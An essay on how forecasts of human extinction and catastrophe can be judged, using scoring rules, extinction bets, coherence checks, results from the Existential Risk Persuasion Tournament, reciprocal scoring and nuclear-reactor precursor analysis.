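The philosopher Karl Popper gave up frequentism partly because of how it treats single events. Suppose someone throws a loaded die thousands of times and slips in one throw of a fair die. The frequency of sixes in the whole series will be close to that of the loaded die, but it seems wrong to give the fair die the same chance of landing on six. Popper concluded that probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of the set-up that produces the event. The fair die has a one in six propensity to land on six, even if someone throws it only once.

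This lets a single event have a probability, but someone still has to decide which conditions belong to the set-up. For a die, people agree that the set-up includes its shape and balance but not the croupier's name. For extinction, the set-up is roughly the present state of the world, which nobody can recreate to repeat the trial. If the world is deterministic and the set-up includes every detail, the propensity is either 0 or 1, and both A and B are wrong.

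On the Bayesian view, a forecast expresses a degree of belief, and the main requirement is that the forecaster's beliefs be coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. The usual argument for this uses bets. Somebody who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for one that is worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would pay $1.10 for two tickets that are together worth $1 whatever the weather, so they would be certain to lose 10 cents.

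Coherence is a weak requirement. A's and B's beliefs both meet it, and so do those of someone who puts the yearly chance at one in a billion. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that calling a probability a degree of belief instead of a propensity doesn't solve the reference class problem. We still need to know which facts about the world should constrain the belief.

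### Judging the method

Höltgen proposes that we judge the method that produced a probability instead of the number alone. On this account, every probability comes from a method that picks out some features of a situation and turns them into a forecast. The actress Angelina Jolie said her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably using data on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she could reasonably treat this as her own risk if she understood that it depended on the doctors' choice of features. Other doctors might have chosen different features and reached a different number without making a mistake.

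The reference class problem then becomes the practical one of choosing a method that is likely to be calibrated on the cases we care about. This works best when there are many cases. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for one individual.

A good track record gives some reason to trust a method's next forecast, as long as that forecast resembles the earlier ones. Höltgen admits that decisions about a few very serious events are the hard case, because we can't assume that forecasts for such a small set will be calibrated, and suggests being more risk-averse about them. Existential risk is harder still, since the track record must come from questions of another kind. Poor performance on those questions would be a good reason to distrust a method's estimate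 of extinction, but even if the method did well, we would still need to argue that its skill carries over.

### What one outcome can do

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is called proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) traces these rules to the 1950s, when meteorologists wanted to reward honest forecasts and compare forecasters' accuracy.

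The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are penalties, so lower is better. The table shows both scores for a 10% forecast and a 0.1% forecast of the same event.

| Rule and outcome | 10% forecast | 0.1% forecast |
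|---|---|---|
| Brier, event does not happen | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Brier, event happens | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| Logarithmic, event does not happen | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 2.30 | 6.91 |

The lower forecast scores better if nothing happens, and the higher one scores better if the event happens. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If nothing happens, the ratio is 1.11 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast, a difference of 0.104. If the event happens, the ratio is 100 to 1 in favour of the higher forecast, a difference of 4.6.

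A forecast that scores better on one event isn't necessarily the better forecast. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance of rolling a six on a fair die and another gives one in six. The first person will score better whenever a six comes up, but the second will score better over many throws. This is why statisticians designed scoring rules for people who forecast repeatedly.

The two rules can also rank two mistaken forecasters differently. Suppose our two forecasters repeat their forecasts of 10% and 0.1% for many similar events, and 3% of the events happen. The 0.1% forecaster has the better average Brier score (0.030 against 0.034), but the 10% forecaster has the better average logarithmic score (0.17 against 0.21).

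*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic scoring rule for existential-risk forecasts because it is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences between small probabilities. If an event happens after one person gave it a chance of 1 in 1,000 and another gave it 1 in 100,000, their Brier scores differ by only 0.002, while their logarithmic scores differ by 4.6. Someone who called the event impossible can recover from a Brier score of 1 on later questions, but not from an infinite logarithmic penalty.

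### Why extinction rewards a forecast of zero

These rules encourage honesty only if somebody applies the penalty in either case. Say a forecaster believes that extinction has probability *q* and reports *p*. The Brier penalty they expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

As *p* changes, the slope of this expression is 2(*p* − *q*). The penalty falls until *p* reaches *q* and rises afterwards, so honesty is the best policy. The expected logarithmic penalty is

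−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

Its slope is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is also zero when *p* equals *q*.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to impose a penalty, so the first term disappears from each expression. The expected penalty is then (1 − *q*)*p*² under the Brier rule and −(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*) under the logarithmic rule. Both are zero when *p* is zero and rise as *p* rises, so anyone not certain of extinction does best by reporting zero. Somebody who thinks extinction is 50% likely expects a Brier penalty of 0.125 if they report 50%, and no penalty if they report zero.

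The effect is smaller for disasters that leave survivors. If the forecaster thinks there is a chance *s* that someone will score the forecasts after the event, then under either rule the best report is

*qs* / (1 − *q* + *qs*)

This is the formula that Ćirković and colleagues derived for the frequency of disasters in survivors' records, with *s* in place of the chance that humanity survives. A forecaster who believes a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, and expects a 10% chance of being scored if it does, gets the best expected score by reporting 9%. For a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, with *s* at 90%, someone who believes 20% would report about 18%. Thomas's objection to the anthropic shadow doesn't apply here, because the formula gives the report with the best expected score, not what it is reasonable to believe.

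A user of Metaculus, a website where people earn points for accurate forecasts, half-jokingly recommended reporting the lowest possible probability of extinction by 2100. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a commenter replied that the temptation to do this for points must be tiny. The commenter guessed a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that the user will be alive and a 15% chance that they will still care about the points, which comes to about 1 in 10,000. Another reader thought that users had a better chance of living that long. The first commenter accepted that the incentive could matter on questions with nearer dates.

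Some forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reported a zero probability of extinction. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that most of the forecasts of exactly zero came from superforecasters. They may have chosen zero because they would face no penalty if extinction happened, but they may also have rounded down or dismissed the question. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the prize money was for things other than extinction forecasts, including persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller disasters that could precede extinction.

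### Payment in advance

An organiser could collect the missing penalty before the event. Under the Brier rule, each forecaster would pay (1 − *p*)² at the start, which is the full penalty if extinction happens. If humanity survived to the closing date, the organiser would return 1 − 2*p*, leaving the forecaster with a total cost of *p*², the correct penalty for survival. Someone who reported 10% would pay 0.81 and get 0.80 back, while someone who reported zero would pay 1 and get 1 back. Both outcomes now affect the forecaster's wealth, so reporting their true probability is again their best strategy, provided that money is worth as much to them now as later.

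A bet can work in the same way. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100 immediately, so Yudkowsky could spend the money even if he is right about the danger. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human values has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the surface of the Earth.

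Doubling the money over thirteen years is equivalent to a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, so Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below that level. We can work out the chance of doom at which it breaks even. With a real interest rate *r*, Caplan could have turned each dollar into (1 + *r*)^13 dollars elsewhere, and the bet gives him $2 with probability 1 − *q*. The two are equal when

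*q* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2

This gives 50% if the real interest rate is 0%, 35% if it is 2% and 0% if it is 5.5%. At 2%, Caplan should accept if he puts the chance of doom below 35%, and Yudkowsky should accept if he puts it above that, assuming that both only want to make money and that Yudkowsky will certainly pay.

Either assumption could be wrong. Yudkowsky commented that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan had won all of his, and he jokingly hoped to use Caplan's winning record to keep the world in existence. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky might default. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance of default, his break-even probability of doom would fall from 35% to about 19%.

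Later bets have steeper terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world has not ended by the start of 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet from 2024. Colbourn's opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports, and Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. At 2% real interest, both bets break even if the chance of doom is about 46%. The opponent in the 2024 bet puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, but someone who thought there was a 40% chance of doom by 2028 could also have taken that side.

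Bets with lower returns could in principle separate smaller probabilities, but interest rates make such bets hard to interpret. Suppose A and B each lend $100 for thirteen years, ask for no real interest and want fair compensation for the chance that the world ends. A needs to get back about $114 and B about $101. An extra percentage point of interest a year also turns $100 into about $114. Someone who saw only the terms of the loan could not tell whether the lender feared catastrophe as much as A does or had a slightly better investment available.

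A pessimist about AI can take their own view seriously and still have little reason to borrow massively to enjoy their last years. Caplan thinks a serious pessimist would borrow, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But someone who sees a 20% chance of doom also sees an 80% chance of having to repay the debt, and may not get much pleasure from the money in the meantime. If they save the money to repay the debt, they gain almost nothing even if they are right.

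Paying in advance fixes the incentive problem in an extinction bet, but nobody would be around to record a win for the pessimist. Every recorded result would therefore be a win for the optimist. A long list of such wins would be no stronger evidence about the risk than the years without extinction that produced them.

### Contradictions within an estimate

We can fault an estimate without waiting for any outcome if it contradicts something else the same person believes. The chance of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2050. B's constant rate of 0.1% a year implies a chance of about 7% by 2100, so someone who accepts that rate can't consistently report 1%.

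Contradictions between related events are harder to notice. On Metaculus, the community forecast for the question in jzima (2017), in *Human extinction by 2100*, is 1%. A related question asks whether extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100, and the forecast there is 22%. Suppose that one person accepts both figures, and also thinks that there is a 10% chance of such a fall by 2080. If the 22% applies to those earlier falls, the chance of a fall by 2080 followed by extinction within 20 years is

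0.10 × 0.22 = 2.2%

All of those extinctions would happen by 2100, so this person's chance of extinction by 2100 must be at least 2.2%, and their 1% is too low. They could raise the 1% to 2.2%, lower the 22% to 10%, or lower the chance of a fall in population to about 4.5%. They have to change at least one number to be coherent, but any of these changes would be enough.

Höltgen gives a reason to follow the rules of probability that doesn't depend on bets. If someone's forecasts of rain are perfectly calibrated, but their chances of rain and no rain don't add up to 100%, their forecasts of no rain can't also be calibrated, and some decisions based on them will turn out worse. The rules of probability let us extend good forecasts to related questions, so a forecaster who breaks them wastes some of what they know.

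A group's forecasts need more care, because a group does not have a single set of beliefs. A reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* noticed that Metaculus's forecasts for separate causes of catastrophe added up to about 14%, while the community forecast for a catastrophe of any kind was about 24%. These figures did not have to match, because different people had answered the different questions and the overall forecast could include causes that had no question of their own. The separate forecasts could also have added up to more than the overall one without contradiction, since two catastrophes could happen before 2100.

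Median forecasts can look contradictory even when the same people answer every question and each person's answers are coherent. Suppose three forecasters each put the total risk at 3%, but one attributes all of it to nuclear war, one to disease and one to AI. The median for each cause is zero, while the median for the total is 3%. The medians published by the Forecasting Research Institute can differ in this way, so checks for coherence should use individual answers.

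### The wording of the question

A person is also incoherent if their probability for an event changes with how the question is asked. Such contradictions can be enormous, judging by the public survey in which switching from percentages to odds cut estimates of extinction risk a millionfold. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock explain that people tend to give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it, and too little, or none, when nothing does. Asking people about a remote catastrophe can therefore change how likely they think it is.

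One precaution they suggest is to let forecasters choose their own points on a scale of outcomes instead of picking from a researcher's list. For example, a forecaster could state the number of deaths that they think a given cause has only a 1% chance of exceeding. Another is to describe the same policy in two ways. If a team wants to keep spending $10 billion a year on watching for asteroids when that is the existing policy, but would not start spending it if the money were still available, then something other than the number of lives saved is affecting its advice.

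They also recommend breaking a remote event into steps, so that forecasters don't have to guess a tiny number directly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance that an engineered disease will end civilisation this century. Asked about the steps, the forecaster gives a 20% chance that someone will release such a disease, a 20% chance that it will then spread around the world, and a 10% chance that a worldwide spread would end civilisation. Those multiply to 0.4%, not 0.1%, so at least one of the four numbers has to change.

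## Can forecasters of catastrophe be checked on other questions?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but the person who made it has usually forecast other things. A proxy question is one that resolves soon and helps us judge forecasts that do not.

Proxy questions could in principle test Assessors A and B much sooner than waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour B's estimate of 0.1% a year over A's 1% by 20 to 1. But if A and B also gave those same chances to 330 smaller events that could happen next year, independent of one another, and none happened, B's forecasts would be favoured by 20 to 1 after a single year. That would be evidence about the smaller events, and it would count against A's estimate of extinction only if the same mistake had affected both sets of forecasts.

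### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that track records can't show skill at estimating the risks of rare events. They worry about a forecaster who is slightly better than others on everyday questions but overestimates one-in-a-million risks by orders of magnitude. Such a forecaster would have the best score, so a government might trust their estimate of extinction risk.

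Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%. The two forecasters predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They find that F would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule, to have a 95% chance of getting a better score than G. They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias in practice.

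The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly on that one. F's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is about 0.000025 per question, while luck makes individual scores vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

### Giving both forecasters the same questions

Most of that luck comes from forecasting different questions. Suppose F says 60% for an event that happens, and G says 60% for another event that doesn't. F gets a better score without being any more skilful. If both had said 60% for the same event, they would have received the same score. A tournament can reduce this luck by asking everyone the same questions.

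On a question whose true probability *p* is below 1%, F's logarithmic penalty is lower than G's by about 0.01 − *p* if the event doesn't happen, and higher by ln(0.01/*p*) if it does. If *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1%, F's gains average 0.005 per question and its losses 0.0025, so F is ahead by 0.0025 on average. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.05, nearly all of it from the rare questions on which the event happens.

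For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, F's average advantage must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average. The number of questions needed is therefore

(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100

If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred is below 1%, and F and G tie on the rest. Comparing them then takes a hundred times as many questions, or about 110,000. The same method works for the Brier rule.

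| Questions | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, all probabilities equally likely | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same for both, all probabilities equally likely | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same for both, all true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

These figures are approximate. With 1,100 questions, only five or six of the events would happen, and allowing for such small numbers raises the logarithmic figure in the last row to about 1,400. Even so, the task is now difficult rather than impossible. The Brier rule's supposed disadvantage also disappears, because it came from luck that the shared questions remove.

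G's bias is also milder than the one Narayanan and Kapoor fear. The events that G overestimates have an average true probability of 0.5%, so G is typically wrong by a factor of about two. A forecaster who gives 1% to events with a true probability of one in a million is easier to detect. After 300 such questions, almost certainly none of the events will have happened, and by the rule of three we can reject an average probability of 1%.

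There is some evidence that real scores reflect skill with small probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, who co-wrote a study of geopolitical forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that numerical precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. These gains would not have been visible if track records couldn't reflect this skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push forecasters towards high estimates. A logarithmic rule can give an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero, so they think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should choose the higher end. But as they say in a footnote, the best report is the mean of the estimates. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% should report 0.37%. This is well above the middle value of 0.1%, but it isn't inflated, because it is the probability this person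 should use when making decisions.

### What remains of the objection

The rule of three still limits what a track record can show about very small probabilities. Confirming that someone's one-in-a-million forecasts are not ten times too low would take about 300,000 questions with no events. The events must also be fairly independent. The answers to three hundred questions about whether particular banks will fail next year could all depend on whether there is a financial crisis.

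The more serious difficulty is that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not transfer to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an accurate election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record should not make us expect aliens, because predicting elections is too different from predicting an alien landing. This is the reference class problem again, applied to the forecaster instead of the event, and asking more questions about elections would not solve it.

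Defenders of existential-risk forecasts reply that the estimates depend on views about nearer events, so we can see who is repeatedly wrong about those. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think someone who has predicted past AI milestones well will probably predict future ones well. How much such a record helps us judge an existential-risk estimate depends on the reasons for the estimate. If a person thinks extinction from AI is unlikely because AI will advance slowly, having underestimated its progress should make them less confident. If they think it is unlikely because people would shut down a dangerous system in time, the same mistakes matter much less.

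### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 169 people for both short-range and long-range forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants forecast first alone, then in groups of either superforecasters or experts, then in mixed groups. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

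They disagreed most about AI. Hadshar gives these median forecasts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. If humanity survives, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002 to 1, which is too small to settle the disagreement.

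Members of each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A general tendency to worry could explain this better than specialist knowledge, since few people are experts on all three.

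The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers discussing the results pointed out that about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long been concerned with existential risk. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. So the difference between the groups may partly reflect who chose to take part and who stayed.

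### Thirty-eight answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

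| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they could all have a single cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. In that case they should count for little more than one result, and each result alone favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

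The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

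Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, though not the trend algorithm.

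The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions are a poor test of catastrophe forecasts, because a rule that always predicts no change will get an excellent score every year until a catastrophe happens.

### Why accuracy did not favour either side

The institute found that the correlations between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate people had given much lower estimates of existential risk than the least accurate, that would have been some reason to prefer the lower estimates.

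This doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistent accuracy from lucky guesses, and only 38 had resolved. Luck also makes measured correlations weaker. If skill and luck each accounted for half the variance in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.14, which the usual tests would not count as significant with 169 people.

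The people most and least worried about AI also disagreed little on the short-range questions. One reader quoted the tournament report's finding that the two groups had "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators. Asking more questions on which they agree would measure skill more precisely but would still provide little evidence about which group is right on AI.

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues find that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. That could also be true of sceptics. But someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet would also make ordinary forecasts for the near future, so the pattern alone can't show that the believers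 were biased.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

The tournament needed another way to reward forecasts for dates after 2030, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that don't communicate. Each person tries to match the other team's median forecast, and closer matches earn larger prizes.

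The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful study. In each case, nobody could gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and they believe that hard work leads everyone to the same answer, they have to work hard too to match her.

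The paper's mathematical model has forecasters who care about the truth as well as the prize. If *a* is the weight a person puts on the truth and *b* the weight they put on matching the others, their best forecast is

(*a* × own estimate + *b* × expected average of the others) / (*a* + *b*)

In the model, each person gets one independent and unbiased piece of information, so their best guess about the others' average is also their best guess about the truth. The formula then gives the person's honest estimate.

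A forecaster's own estimate of existential risk can differ widely from what they expect the other team to say. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is 10%, expects the other team to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth. The forecast that best balances these aims is 1.9%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this danger and think that using forecasters with good records reduces it, because nobody would have reason to expect them to be biased. But a good record on short-term questions doesn't guarantee that others will trust someone's judgement about extinction.

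Another problem the paper discusses is that a forecaster who has found an obscure but important article might ignore it because the other team won't have seen it. Large teams help because, if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. Forecasters might also be lazy, or cheat by agreeing their answers with a friend on the other team, so organisers need to monitor the discussions and keep the teams anonymous.

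Karger and colleagues tested the method in an experiment with 1,284 people in June 2021. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told one group that the best Brier scores would win $100, another that the prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that the winners would be drawn by lot.

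On the main measure, which used each person's middle estimate, the reciprocal group was about as accurate as the Brier group, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can encourage effort when data are plentiful and the answer will be known within a month. In those conditions, the truth is a good guess at what a skilled panel will say. When forecasting a century ahead, most people have only their general views about the world to go on. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the experimental results but doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about AI extinction. They also warn that the tournament's published medians now give future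 participants an easy way to predict each other. A later tournament could therefore show more agreement without any new evidence.

Participants in the tournament gave their own estimates separately from their predictions of other people's estimates, so they could try to win without misreporting their beliefs. The top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score had a median estimate of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the top fifth, only five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group.

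Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting each other, so their scores may not show that better forecasters are less worried. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Karger's 2025 paper also reports that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, anyone far from the median will get a poor reciprocal score, even if they are right about the risk. If most participants had been very worried, the sceptics would probably have scored worst.

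### Tiny probabilities

Question wording and random error can both distort estimates of tiny probabilities. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events, partly because there is more room for error in that direction. Someone estimating a risk of 0.1% can overshoot by several percentage points but undershoot by at most 0.1 points. Random errors will therefore raise the average of many such estimates, even if nobody is especially fearful. Taking the median reduces this problem but doesn't help if most people err in the same direction.

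After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute said in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that it planned to find and test better ways of asking for low probabilities. In its 2025 follow-up, it still listed work on such methods among its plans. It could test them on events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, but a method that works there might still fail for extinction, where the forecaster has no frequency to remember or look up.

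### Questions that would divide the two sides

If ordinary short-range questions don't separate optimists from pessimists, researchers can look for ones that do. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would be expected to change their minds the most. In 2024 the institute published *Conditional Trees*, another AI case study on finding informative questions.

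Suppose the worried group thinks a possible warning sign is 80% likely to appear by 2030, and the sceptics think it is 1% likely. The table shows one coherent way each group might respond.

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% |
| If the warning sign appears | 24% | 3% |
| If it does not appear | 4% | 0.09% |

The worried group's estimate is currently about 170 times the sceptics'. That ratio would fall either way, to 8 if the warning sign appeared and to about 44 if it did not. Either result would also be evidence about whose view of AI was more accurate. The sign's appearance would favour the worried group by 80 to 1, and its absence would favour the sceptics by about 5 to 1.

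Stating these responses in advance makes the result harder to explain away and can expose contradictions immediately. The sceptics gave the sign a 1% chance, so its appearance could multiply their 0.12% estimate by at most 100, and they could not coherently promise to raise that estimate above 12%.

Near-term questions on which these forecasters disagree may be hard to find. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the institute's follow-up to the tournament traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Two forecasters may disagree about whether societies usually adapt to new dangers and still expect the same events before 2030.

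A survey after the tournament tested one possible source of disagreement, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. Without assuming AGI, the superforecasters who responded gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the experts gave 2%. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. The survey's extinction questions were worded slightly differently from the tournament's, so these comparisons are rough.

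The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070 and six times with it, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the difference. The answers given under that assumption also limit how much the superforecasters should change their estimates because of their mistakes about AI progress. Even if they had become convinced that AGI would arrive by 2070, their own answers imply a risk of about 1%, still below the experts' 2%. They might give a higher figure for a much earlier arrival, but the survey had no separate question about that.

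One of the tournament's questions is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Either result will be evidence about the speed of AI progress, but only indirect evidence about whether AGI would kill everyone.

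## What do near misses and smaller disasters add?

Near misses and smaller disasters can test a forecast of catastrophe more directly than questions that resolve soon, which test the forecasters. Near misses, also called precursors, are events that could have led to the catastrophe but stopped short of it. Smaller disasters are of the same kind as the catastrophe. Both happen more often than the catastrophe itself, so they provide more data.

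To use near misses, an analyst splits the hazard rate into two factors:

catastrophe rate = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss turns into a catastrophe

If Assessors A and B both expect about 110 serious nuclear crises in a thousand years, they differ only over the second factor, which is about one in eleven for A and one in 110 for B. Only evidence about that factor could help us choose between them.

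### Precursors in nuclear power

American regulators have used this method on reactors since 1979 to help prevent core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the work to a 1978 review that recommended studying precursors as they occurred. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up the programme the following summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The data were unusually good, because the law requires operators to report every failure of a safety function, and inspectors based at each plant would notice if they didn't. For the first study, analysts examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors.

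The analysts estimate the second factor separately for each precursor. They start with an event tree, a diagram of the safety systems that would have to work to prevent core damage. They mark the equipment that failed in the real event as failed, give everything else its usual chance of failing, and multiply the chances along each path that ends in core damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the general threshold for a precursor at a total of one in a million across these paths, and the threshold for a significant precursor at one in a thousand.

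In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that a leak had corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission described a cavity about the size and shape of a football, with about six inches of steel gone and only the stainless-steel lining left. The operator later discovered that debris could have blocked the sump, from which pumps would recirculate cooling water after a large leak, and could also have disabled the high-pressure pumps.

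The lining had held, so the question was how much these faults had raised the chance of core damage while they lasted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) puts the increase at 0.6% over one year, about a hundred times the plant's normal yearly risk. Most of it comes from one sequence of events:

- The lining breaks and causes a large leak (about 2.6% in a year).
- Debris then blocks the sump (20%).
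- The operators fail to restore cooling (80%).

Multiplying these gives 0.42%, and other sequences supply the rest.

These figures came from studying how individual parts could fail, rather than from counting how often reactors with a hole in the lid had melted down. Experts estimated how large the cavity had been a year earlier, and engineers simulated its growth and compared the results with the strength of the metal. Laboratory tests showed that the high-pressure pumps would soon fail if the water carried even a little fibre. The figure for the sump came from a study of 69 plants. The standard model had put the chance of a blocked sump at 1 in 20,000, which is 4,000 times lower than the new figure for a large leak.

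The result is still uncertain. Varying the assumptions about leaks gave estimates from 0.3% to 3%, and using the old sump figure lowered the estimate to 0.2%. But anyone who doubts the 0.6% can see which input to challenge and how much it affects the estimate.

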